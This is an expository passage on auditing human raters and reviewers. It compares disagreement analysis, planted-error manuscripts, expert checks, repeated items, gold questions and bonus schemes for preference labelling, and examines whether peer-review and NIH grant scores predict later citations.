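In simulations with five raters per request, verdicts changed on 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. These changes would be expected if the halves differed in strictness, and they don't show which half was right. The simulations also removed half the raters, far more than just a few bad ones.

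Ghafouri and colleagues found a smooth spread of inconsistency ratios with no separate cluster of bad raters, so there may be no such group to remove. Raters' demographics and attitudes predicted almost none of the variation. In their statistical model, differences between people account for only about 11% of the variance in the ratio, and differences between themes account for about half. Much of the inconsistency that seems to come from unreliable raters may therefore come from difficult topics.

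### Why raters disagree

An agreement rate combines several causes of disagreement that call for different remedies. Having several people judge each pair, and some of them judge it twice, distinguishes some of these causes.

| Cause | The same rater, asked again | Other raters | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often changes the answer | Disagree with this rater even on easy pairs | Attention checks |
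| Ambiguous or evenly matched pair | Often changes the answer | Split on this pair, agree on others | A tie option |
| Different reading of "helpful" | Repeats the answer | Split in the same way on many pairs | Written reasons, interviews, clearer instructions |
| Different values | Repeats the answer | Split on contested topics | The same, though clearer instructions won't remove the split |

Agreement rates alone can help with the first two rows if there are enough easy pairs and enough raters, but they can't separate the last two. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters and analysing differential item functioning, a method from educational testing. It looks for items that groups answer differently even when their members are alike on what the test measures. If one group prefers gentler answers only when the instructions say "helpful", the word is a more likely cause than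 the group's values. Developers could also define the word more precisely and see whether the disagreement goes away.

Asking people for their reasons is more direct. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between researchers and used a language model to classify the causes of disagreement. The most common causes were different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise (23%), and different weights on importance, novelty and tractability (21%). In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Both found the text confusing in 6%, and in 5% it was unclear how far the proposal answered its question. The remaining 19% had other causes.

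Roughly a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading or missing knowledge, which a second look or a better-informed colleague could fix. A similar share came from predictions about research that nobody had yet done, and these don't fit neatly into the table. Two people can share values, read the same instructions carefully and still expect different results, and nobody can tell who was right until the results are in.

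Buyl and colleagues tried to find unjustified choices without asking anyone. They had GPT-4o judge which of two answers each of 21 principles favours, such as not helping with illegal activity. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, they counted a rater's choice of the other answer as arbitrary. Raters chose arbitrarily in 28.9% of such cases in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and in 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a Chinese dataset on safety.

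These should not all be counted as errors, because the raters had not been given the 21 principles. In the PKU dataset, raters went against the consensus in 20.0% of cases when choosing the more helpful answer and 14.0% when choosing the safer one, so some of the apparent arbitrariness depends on the question. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because GPT-4o had also decided what the consensus was.

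On HH-RLHF, reward models trained on the human choices went against the principles in 21% to 23% of cases, less often than the humans did. This is some evidence that part of the human rate was random error, which training averaged away. Most of it seems to have been systematic enough for the models to learn.

### Whether to keep dissenting labels

Wang and colleagues argue on practical grounds for filtering out pairs where even the three closest labels are far apart. They think the task was probably too subjective or the raters missed something important, and that a reward model learns little from such a pair. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* filters more strictly, using only the "much better" preferences for its reward model because people didn't reliably repeat the weaker ones. If dissenting labels are mostly random, removing them brings the reward model closer to what attentive raters think.

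Dissenting labels may contain useful information, which is a reason to keep them. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, which aims to make models reflect a range of human values, argue that some disagreement is a legitimate difference of values. Majority labels don't show whether anyone objected. Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this, but want developers to check first that a label expresses a preference at all.

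Filtering out real disagreement can make a reward model treat a contested choice as nearly settled. If 73% of people prefer the first of two answers, the model should learn a gap of 1 between the answers' scores. But if five people label the pair and only the three who agree best are kept, those three will favour the first answer in about 87% of panels, and the learned gap rises to 1.9. A simple majority vote has the same effect. A larger gap would be right if the 27% had been choosing at random, but the five labels can't distinguish random choices from real disagreement.

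A reward model can preserve dissent by learning an uneven split from single labels on many similar pairs, but measuring the split on one particular pair requires many raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, includes responses from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts. With ten people, an estimate of a 73% share still has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

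Removing raters who disagree with others is the riskiest option, because it removes careful dissenters along with careless raters, as in the earlier example of the four raters who always chose the longer answer. Removing raters who contradict themselves is safer. A rater who dissents and gives the same answer a week later may have misunderstood the instructions or may hold an unpopular view, and in either case the developer should talk to the rater before deleting the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by such tests improves the trained reward model. Their own inconsistency ratio would be a poor filter, since it could remove raters just for being lenient.

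## Testing individual raters with planted answers and repeated items

Testing a rater on items where the auditor already knows what a good answer looks like gives more direct evidence about that rater than disagreement in existing data does. Medical journals tried this in the 1990s by putting deliberate mistakes into a manuscript, sending it to their reviewers and counting how many of the mistakes each one reported.

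### Manuscripts with planted errors

*Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (William Baxt and colleagues, 1998) describes a test in which *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent its reviewers a made-up trial of a migraine treatment with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 people who sent back a review missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

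Godlee and colleagues got a similar result the same year with a real paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. They added eight weaknesses and sent the paper to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Godlee and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports would help, and neither did. One group did not know it was in a study, and the groups' results did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that knowing about the study made the others try harder.

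The largest test used 607 reviewers at the *BMJ* and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or about 30%. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with under 40% of those who did not reject the paper.

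These counts can understate what a reviewer saw. One reviewer in a *BMJ* test with eight planted errors later wrote to Times Higher Education about having called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller report. An editor would find that review useful, but it scores three out of eight.

Reviewers seem to differ by more than luck. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 in the number of major errors reviewers found in the first of Schroter and colleagues' papers. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of spotting each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4. On these figures, differences between reviewers account for a little over half of the variance in scores, so one paper with nine errors is a rough but usable test of a reviewer. Some of those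 differences may reflect how many flaws reviewers bother to write down.

Schroter and colleagues had also randomly assigned the reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. According to a register of peer-review experiments kept by ASAPbio, a scientific-publishing nonprofit, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group at first, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), a meta-analysis, pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback from editors, with 616 reviewers in total. It found no effect on the quality of reviews, although the trials varied too much to rule one out.

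Planted errors can also test easier ways of judging a reviewer. Callaham and colleagues (1998) compared how many planted flaws reviewers found in a fictitious manuscript with editors' ratings of their reviews and with how often their recommendations matched the journal's decisions. Reviewers with high ratings reported twice as many flaws as those with low ratings. Agreement with the journal's decisions was only weakly related to finding flaws, and Callaham and colleagues concluded that it could not replace the editors' ratings. This is unusually direct evidence on whether agreement identifies good judges, because whether a reviewer found a planted flaw does not depend on anyone's opinion of the paper.

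### When the auditor is biased

Editors' ratings did better, but each rating is itself another person's judgement. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues tested how good such judgements are by having 7,740 volunteers at the NeurIPS 2022 conference rate the quality of 9,870 reviews on a seven-point scale. The volunteers included authors, reviewers and the senior reviewers who oversee them.

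When two people rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better in 28% to 32% of cases, depending on the criterion and excluding ties. Reviewers of papers at the 2016 conference disagreed at a similar rate, 25% to 30%. Goldberg and colleagues also fitted Cortes and Lawrence's model of reviewers' scores and found that, after subtracting harshness, about 41% of the variance in ratings of reviews was common to all raters, compared with 50% for papers. Having people rate reviews therefore adds a second judgement about as unreliable as the reviewers' own.

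Goldberg and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to see whether the length of a review affects its rating. They took ten reviews and made a longer version of each without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions as sentences. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. Each of 458 people saw either the original or the padded version of one review, for a paper they had not reviewed themselves.

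The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. That difference is about three quarters of the model's estimate of the standard deviation in true quality for reviews in general. The largest effect was on "coverage", where padded reviews scored 0.83 higher on a five-point scale, but people also thought the padded reviews showed more understanding of the paper. Senior reviewers' ratings rose by 0.39, compared with 0.58 for ordinary reviewers, but there were only 124 senior reviewers, so it is unclear whether experience reduces the effect.

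Authors had a different bias, towards reviews that recommended accepting their papers. Goldberg and colleagues matched 418 pairs of reviews. The two reviews in each pair were of the same paper, were similar in length and had similar ratings from people other than the authors, but one recommended acceptance and the other rejection. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average, even though the ratings had no consequences for anyone.

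People might also have been careless because their judgments had no consequences, so raters with more at stake could be less easily swayed by padding. But the trial makes it hard to treat an expert as a neutral reference. If experts in a field give extra credit for repeated text, a company's senior raters may well do the same with chatbot answers. They would then mark down a junior rater who preferred the more concise answer.

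### Expert checks

A company can check a preference rater by having an expert label some of the same pairs and counting how often the rater and expert agree. Liu and colleagues calculate how many pairs this takes, again assuming that a rater either pays attention to a pair or chooses at random.

Let $h$ be the share of pairs that the rater does carefully. On the others, the rater agrees with the expert half the time. On a careful pair, agreement depends on how clear-cut the choice is. Suppose a share $p$ of careful raters would choose the first answer, and the expert would choose it with probability $p_e$. If the two choose independently, they agree with probability

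$$p\,p_e + (1-p)(1-p_e) = \frac{1+c}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

The number $c$ is 1 if everybody would choose the same answer, 0 if either side is evenly split, and negative if the expert leans the other way from the raters. Let $c'$ be its average over the pairs in the check. Combining careful and careless pairs gives

$$P(\text{agree with expert}) = h\,\frac{1+c'}{2} + (1-h)\,\frac12 = \frac{1+c'h}{2}$$

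If raters and expert both split about 82 to 18 in favour of the same answer on every pair, then $c' = 0.4$. A rater who is always careful then agrees with the expert 70% of the time. One who flips a coin on every fifth pair agrees 66% of the time, only four percentage points less, even though a fifth of the work is worthless.

Suppose the company wants to tell these two raters apart. It accepts a 5% risk of passing the rater with $h = 0.8$ and wants an 80% chance of passing the one with $h = 1$. By the usual formula for comparing a proportion with a fixed value, the number of pairs is

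$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.66 \times 0.34} + 0.842\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30}}{0.70-0.66}\right)^2 \approx 850$$

Liu and colleagues also reach a pessimistic conclusion, using real datasets. They calculated the smallest error that any test could achieve, even one that used the exact split of opinion on every pair. For three of four datasets, reducing this error to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 pairs, because most of the choices were close. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly check would cover a large part of the work. They point out that a company that can pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

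More pairs also won't help if the rater's taste differs from the expert's. A careful rater whose preferences match the expert's less well, with $c' = 0.3$ instead of 0.4, agrees with the expert on 65% of pairs, slightly less than the 66% for the rater who skips a fifth of the work. A company that judged raters by agreement alone would dismiss the careful rater instead of the one who skips work.

### Repeated items

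Liu and colleagues propose checking whether raters agree with themselves. The company slips some pairs into the work twice and counts how often the rater gives the same answer. Differences in taste between raters don't affect this count, because a rater with unusual preferences should have the same preferences the second time.

A careful rater will still change some answers. Liu and colleagues write the rate of such changes as $\delta/2$, so that

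$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = h\left(1-\frac{\delta}{2}\right) + (1-h)\,\frac12 = \frac12 + \frac{h(1-\delta)}{2}$$

This has the same form as the expert formula, with $1-\delta$ in place of $c'$. If careful raters contradict themselves on 5% of pairs, $\delta$ is 0.1. The rater with $h = 1$ gives the same answer on 95% of repeated pairs, and the rater with $h = 0.8$ does so on 86%. Telling them apart takes about 70 repeats instead of 850 expert checks.

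The advantage depends heavily on how clear-cut the pairs are and how consistent careful raters are. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

| Test | Result if $h = 0.8$ | Result if $h = 1$ | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert check, $c' = 0.2$ | 58% | 60% | 3,750 |
| Expert check, $c' = 0.4$ | 66% | 70% | 850 |
| Expert check, $c' = 0.8$ | 82% | 90% | 120 |
| Repeats, careful raters change 5% of answers | 86% | 95% | 70 |
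| Repeats, careful raters change 15% | 78% | 85% | 200 |
| Repeats, careful raters change 25% | 70% | 75% | 500 |

The 5% figure may be optimistic. The ten people who compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions changed about a third of their choices within three days. They had five options, though, which leaves more room for small changes. If careful raters change 30% of their answers, repeats are no better than expert checks with $c' = 0.4$.

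However, the formula assumes that a rater who is careful with a pair the first time is also careful the second time. If the rater's attention the second time is independent of the first, the rater is careful both times with only $h^2$ of pairs, or 64% for $h = 0.8$. That rater would repeat 79% of answers, and about 28 repeats would be enough. Real raters probably fall between these two cases, since tiredness comes and goes but long, dull answers are tempting to skip every time.

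A company also has to find out how often careful raters change their answers, because 86% consistency could be poor on easy pairs or good on hard ones. It is safest to compare raters who repeat the same pairs. Even then, some raters may be more consistent because they have settled preferences about subjects on which others are unsure.

The bigger weakness is that a rater can score well on repeated items by following any fixed rule. The rater who always picks the longer answer repeats 100% of choices, compared with the careful rater's 95%. A rater who always picks the first answer shown would also score 100%, but the company can catch that person by swapping the order the second time. It can't catch the rater who picks by length this way, because changing which answer is longer would change the pair.

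An expert check can catch the rater who always picks the longer answer, but only if the expert doesn't share that preference. If the expert chooses the longer answer in 55% of pairs, the rater agrees with the expert 55% of the time, which is low enough to stand out. If the expert chooses it in 70% of pairs, the rater's agreement is 70%, the same as a fully careful rater's in the example above. The padding trial at NeurIPS is a reason to suspect that experts may also favor length.

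### Gold questions

A gold question tests a preference rater the way a planted error tests a peer reviewer. The company mixes a few pairs with known answers into the ordinary work and checks whether the rater gets them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that good gold questions must have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the rater was careful if raters split evenly on the question, and raters who can recognise the gold questions can save their effort for those.

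To find such questions with little effort, they pick the pairs for which a reward model's predicted probability is closest to 0 or 1. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs with the most extreme probabilities.

They tested the method on 90 workers from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. Each worker read nine pairs of answers to requests such as how to bully a classmate anonymously, and picked the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions. For half of the workers, these looked like the rest. The other half saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. All the workers knew that a bonus worth half their base pay depended on the checks.

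Liu, Cai and colleagues then looked at the workers' accuracy on the other seven pairs:

| Type of gold question | Workers who got both right | Workers who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told workers what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In both groups, workers who passed were more accurate than workers who failed. The experiment is too small to support Liu, Cai and colleagues' further conclusion that realistic gold questions separate good workers from bad ones better than explicit instructions do. With 45 workers in each group and seven pairs per worker, the accuracy gap between workers who passed and those who failed differs by only four points between the groups, and that difference has a standard error of about five points.

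The attention check was also slightly unfair. In the version Liu, Cai and colleagues print, one of its two instructions told workers to select the more harmful answer, although the task was to select the safer one. A worker who read both answers and followed the general instructions would have failed. A few such conscientious workers would have raised the average accuracy of the group that failed and narrowed the gap with the group that passed.

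Two questions are also very few for judging an individual. A worker who answers by flipping a coin gets both right a quarter of the time, while one who is right on 95% of such questions misses at least one about a tenth of the time. With ten questions, a worker flipping a coin would almost never get them all right, but the good worker would get them all right only about 60% of the time, so the company would have to allow a mistake or two. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens of questions, and up to a hundred, partly because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

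### Where the answer key comes from

The editors who planted errors in manuscripts knew the right answers because they had put the errors there themselves. In the Prolific experiment, the answer key came from people's earlier choices. A team that trains a reward model on raters' labels and then uses the model to pick gold questions is checking new raters against old ones. If the old raters shared a bias, the model will have learned it, and new raters with the same bias will pass more easily.

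The experiment's measure of accuracy has the same origin. Liu, Cai and colleagues counted an answer to one of the seven ordinary pairs as correct if it matched the dataset's label, and used only pairs for which a reward model gave the labelled answer a probability above 90%. The result therefore shows that people who agree with earlier raters on two easy pairs also tend to agree with them on seven fairly easy ones. Agreeing with earlier raters is probably close to being right on questions as plain as whether to help a bully, but it would be less convincing evidence of accuracy on questions of tone or caution.

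Picking the pairs the model is most certain about also makes the questions easy. In the experiment, a second reward model gave the preferred answer in both gold pairs a probability above 99.99%. An auditor can use questions like these to catch a rater who isn't reading, but not to tell whether an attentive rater has good judgement. By contrast, the errors in the *BMJ*'s manuscripts were so hard to spot that the average reviewer found fewer than a third of the major ones. The most useful questions for an auditor are those that good raters usually get right and poor raters usually get wrong.

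Some of the pairs a reward model is most certain about may be ones where several signs point to the same answer, for instance where the better answer is also longer. A rater who looks only at length would get those right. To catch such raters, a company could include pairs where the shorter answer is better, or make its own by adding a factual error and two paragraphs of filler to a good answer. It would then know the right answer because it planted the error itself, as the medical editors did. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts screen the questions the model proposes, which would remove some wrong answers from the key but also bring back the experts' own biases.

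### Why a bonus draws effort towards the pass mark

Companies can use any of these tests to set raters' pay as well as to decide whom to keep. Once they do, raters have a reason to work out how much care they need to take to pass.

Suppose a company pays a bonus to everyone who repeats at least 86% of their answers, the rate expected from a rater who is careful with 80% of pairs. If the test is short, a rater exactly at that level will miss the bonus about half the time by chance, so raters have a reason to aim higher. If the test is long, the measured rate will be close to the true one, and a rater slightly above the pass mark is almost sure of the bonus, so the effort of taking more care would earn them nothing.

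As a rough example, suppose the bonus is worth 1 to the rater, and being careful with a share $h$ of pairs takes effort equivalent to $0.5h^2$. With 100 repeats, the rater does best by being careful with a little over 90% of pairs. With 1,000 repeats, the company measures the rater more accurately, but the rater's best choice falls to about 86%.

Liu, Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For a fixed pass mark, the rater's best level of effort moves towards the mark as the number of test items $n$ grows. If the rater stayed a fixed distance above the mark, the chance of missing the bonus would shrink exponentially. Because the rater cuts the margin instead, that chance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. A low mark meant to weed out the worst raters therefore also gives the others a reason to take less care. A company that uses a pass mark should set it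 close to the level of care it wants, and raise it as the test gets longer.

Another option is to pay in proportion to the test score, so that a little more care always earns a little more. Liu and colleagues compare the two schemes by how much the company loses because it can't see each rater's effort directly. The company loses money because raters dislike risk and must be paid extra to accept income that depends partly on luck. Under proportional pay, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ test items, and they prove that no other scheme can shrink it faster. Four times as many test items cut the loss to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a pass mark. However, Liu, Cai and colleagues note that a pass mark lets the company fix the level of effort more exactly.

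Better tests also reduce the company's loss. At $h = 0.8$, one repeat from the first example gives about nine times as much information about a rater's care as one expert check with $c' = 0.4$. Under proportional pay, the company would therefore need about nine times as many expert checks as repeats to reduce its loss by the same amount.

All of this assumes that raters can score better only by being more careful. That isn't true of repeated items, which raters can answer consistently by applying a simple rule instead of reading. A company that pays raters for consistency alone therefore gives them a reason to stop reading. It would be safer to use repeats to decide which raters to look at more closely, and to tie pay to gold questions on which simple rules give the wrong answer.

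### Testing people who are not employees

Chatbot users also supply preferences. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Unlike some hired raters, the user knows what the question meant, but they have no particular reason to choose carefully. The company can't easily plant gold questions in someone's private conversation or ask them to judge the same pair again.

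Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often. If careful people prefer the stronger model in a share $\mu$ of comparisons, then a user who is attentive to a share $\eta$ of them and flips a coin on the rest picks it with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

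With $\mu = 0.74$, a fully attentive user ($\eta = 1$) picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user with $\eta = 0.2$ picks it 55% of the time. The formula is the same as for the expert check, except that the stronger model replaces the expert and $2\mu - 1$, or 0.48, replaces $c'$. About 40 choices are enough to tell these two users apart, but telling $\eta = 0.8$ from $\eta = 1$ would take about 550.

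A user's choices alone can't show whether the user is careless or the models are close in quality. Someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive if $\mu = 0.6$, or attentive to a fifth of the comparisons if $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li therefore assume that the company knows $\mu$, perhaps from having its own staff label a few tens of comparisons, and that it is the same for all users. An error in a shared $\mu$ doesn't change how users rank by attentiveness. Differences in $\mu$ between users matter more, because someone who asks only simple questions, which both models answer equally well, will look careless however closely they read.

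Cai and Li tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices and a random number generator made the others. Cai and Li ranked the users by estimated attentiveness, dropped the bottom fifth and trained a small model by DPO on the remaining choices. In four comparisons, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by between one and six percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%. This shows that the calculation works when users follow the formula exactly, but not that real users do. Real users who like long answers would look attentive whenever the stronger model wrote more.

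The size of the gap between the two models made a large difference to how well the method found careless users:

| Share of comparisons the stronger model wins | Win rate, all users | After filtering by estimate | After filtering by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When both answers came from the same model, the estimates contained no information and filtering had no effect. Large gaps in quality between the two answers make careless users easy to find, but Cai and Li warn that the losing answers can then be so poor that training on them helps less. A company improving a strong model will often want to compare two nearly equal versions of it, and those comparisons provide the least information about whether the user was paying attention.

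## Whether reviewers' scores predict later results

Planted errors test reviewers only on flaws that someone thought to plant. Later results are a broader check. If the papers a reviewer recommends consistently turn out well and the ones they reject turn out badly, the reviewer probably has good judgement, even if colleagues disagreed at the time. Researchers can't directly measure how well a paper turns out, so they use an outcome proxy, most often the number of citations it receives.

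### Conference papers, years later

Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of the 414 papers presented there. They used the logarithm of each citation count so that a few papers with thousands of citations wouldn't dominate the result. The correlation between a paper's average review score and this measure was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so they detected no relationship between score and later influence among accepted papers.

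They also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, of which 427 had appeared at another conference or in a journal. Among the rejected papers, the correlation was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.038. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

That conclusion may be too strong, because range restriction would produce a gap of this kind even if reviewers were equally perceptive about all papers. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and the conference simply took the top quarter. A correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers then implies about 0.29 in the whole pool and 0.15 among the accepted papers. The observed 0.05 is lower than 0.15, but only by 1.8 standard errors. (The calculation also treats the 680 papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace as typical of all the rejected ones.)

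Reviewers also rated whether the paper might have a major impact and how confident they were in their own reviews. Both ratings predicted citations better than the score did. Among accepted papers, the impact rating had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and the confidence rating had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also makes a paper easier to cite. If they are right, the confidence rating was partly a measure of presentation.

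Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, compared how well reviewers' scores and authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations. Authors with several submissions to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning ranked their papers just after the deadline. Su and colleagues then counted citations over 16 months and compared the counts for each author's highest- and lowest-ranked papers, and again for the papers with the author's highest and lowest final review scores.

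| Average citations | By author's ranking | By review score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, higher paper | 27.4 | 25.6 |
| Accepted, lower paper | 13.8 | 17.6 |
| Rejected, higher paper | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Rejected, lower paper | 6.4 | 9.2 |

They conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. The evidence is good for rejected papers, but for accepted papers it depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors had ranked first and reviewers had scored below the authors' other submissions. With 280 authors in this comparison, that paper added 3.5 citations to a group's average if each author contributed one paper to each group. Without it, the gap in average citations between the higher and lower groups would shrink from 13.5 to about 10.0 under the authors' rankings and widen from 7.9 to about 11.4 under the reviewers' scores, reversing the result. The 75th percentiles,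 which one extreme paper barely affects, are 21 citations in the higher group and 15 in the lower for both methods.

### Does a lone enthusiast know something?

When one reviewer praises a paper that everyone else dislikes, an auditor wants to know whether that reviewer made a mistake or noticed something the others missed. Some research funders act on the second possibility by using a "golden ticket", which lets one panel member fund a proposal that the rest would reject.

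*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) compared rules for choosing among 10,625 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020. Each rule chose the same number of papers, equal to 10% of those accepted that year. The outcome was a paper's citation percentile among that year's submissions after two years. Choosing by average score did 6.6 percentile points better than a lottery. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after adjusting for the average score, did 1.1 points worse than a lottery, a difference well within chance.

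Wang also paired papers that had the same average score, number of reviewers and year, but where only one had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated bar for acceptance. Across the 698 pairs with known citations, the papers with such a reviewer ranked 0.2 percentile points higher in citations (95% interval −2.6 to 2.8).

So the typical ICLR reviewer who was alone in liking a paper showed no insight into its future citations. This is some evidence for treating isolated dissent as noise, but citations measure popularity. A paper that appeals to one reviewer in four may later appeal to a minority of readers, and its citation count will be low even if that minority is right. Wang adds that an average over all rescued papers doesn't show whether the rule finds more of the rare, exceptional ones. The data also can't show whether a few particular reviewers have good judgment when they dissent,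 because ICLR gives reviewers a new alias for every paper.

Wang could not find citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers. Filling in the missing records under three different assumptions did not change the ranking of the rules, but these data can't rule out that the lone supporters were right specifically about the papers with missing records.

### One set of NIH grants, two headlines

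In the largest follow-up of grant review, two economists analysed 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH gives each application a percentile score, and lower is better. The economists compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. A score that was worse by one standard deviation, about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. They concluded that peer review adds information that an applicant's CV does not contain.

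A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They analyzed only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, since NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, scores accounted for 0.8% of the variance in citations. A random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

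Both sets of numbers can be right. Fang and colleagues found that each percentile point was worth 9.6 citations on average. The scores in their sample had a standard deviation of about 5.6, and the citation counts one of about 610, because a few grants led to enormously influential papers. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \text{slope} \times \frac{\text{SD of scores}}{\text{SD of citations}} \approx 9.6 \times \frac{5.6}{610} \approx 0.09$$

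and its square is 0.008, the 0.8% that Fang and colleagues report. Yet ten percentile points at the same slope come to 96 citations, a third of the 291 that an average grant in the full sample produced. The economists reported how much the average changes with the score, and Fang and colleagues reported how well the score picks out individual grants. An agency that funds thousands of grants can gain a good deal from scores that are nearly useless for predicting any one of them.

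Dropping the worst-scored quarter of the grants seems to matter less than the choice of statistic. In the full sample, before any adjustments, each point corresponded to about 6 citations (2% of 291). With a standard deviation of 10.2 for scores and 574 for citations, the correlation is still only about 0.1. This conversion from a percentage model is rough, but it suggests that scores would also have looked like poor predictors in the original data by the standards of the reanalysis.

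Fang and colleagues also object that newer grants tended to have better scores and benefited from a general rise in citations. The economists compared grants within the same committee and year, which addresses most of this problem. The more important limitation is that both analyses include only grants that NIH funded.

The weak correlation is the more relevant result for an auditor. An auditor can't conclude that a reviewer misjudged a grant just because it later did badly, since well-reviewed grants often do badly too.

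### Results seen only for selected work

Wang points out that most studies of grant review have scores for every application but outcomes only for the winners, and repeats an earlier warning that a correlation among winners is not a valid test of the scores. One reason is range restriction, and another is that low-scoring work gets funded or accepted only if it has something else in its favour. NIH funded about 1% of the grants in the economists' sample despite scores worse than 50, and within this group the worse scores went with more citations. Programme staff presumably picked these applications because they saw promise the committee had missed. The scores would look more accurate if NIH had funded a random sample of poorly scored applications instead.

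The same thing may have happened at NeurIPS, where area chairs could argue for a paper with middling scores. If they did so mainly for promising papers, the correlation among accepted papers would fall below the 0.15 expected from range restriction alone.

NIH came closer to a fair test by accident in 2009, when the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, an economic stimulus law, gave it money for grants that had missed the usual cutoff. Wang describes a follow-up at NIH's heart, lung and blood institute that compared 165 of these grants with 458 that had met the cutoff and found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar. However, the 165 were not chosen at random from the rejected applications, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

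Comparing accepted papers with rejected ones introduces another distortion. *Science of science* (2022) observes that publication in a high-ranked journal itself raises a paper's citations. Suppose all the submitted papers are equally good, and each would receive 30 citations if the journal accepted it and 20 if it went elsewhere. If a reviewer decides by flipping a coin and the editor always follows the advice, the papers the reviewer recommended will average 30 citations and the others 20. The reviewer will appear able to pick better papers, and this error grows with the reviewer's influence on the decision.

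Studies that stay on one side of the line avoid the boost, because every paper in the comparison either received it or didn't. That is a real strength of the NeurIPS, ICLR and NIH analyses. The price is that they can't see how reviewers separate the best work from the worst. (Rejected papers don't escape entirely, since the better-scored ones may go on to better-known journals and receive a boost there.)

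### Fame, topic and convenience

Citations are also biased in ways unrelated to selection. Well-known authors attract readers whatever the merits of a given paper. *Influence of Reviewer Interaction Network on Long-term Citations* (2017), a study of the *Journal of High Energy Physics*, reports that in irregular cases the author's reputation often influenced whether the journal accepted a paper. If an author's name sways both reviewers and later readers, scores will predict citations better than they predict quality.

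In the NIH data, a score one standard deviation worse went with 20% fewer citations before the economists adjusted for applicants' publication records, and 15% fewer afterwards. So about a quarter of the scores' apparent predictive power came from information that anyone could have read off the CV. It may be legitimate for reviewers to use some of that information, since people who have done good work often do more of it.

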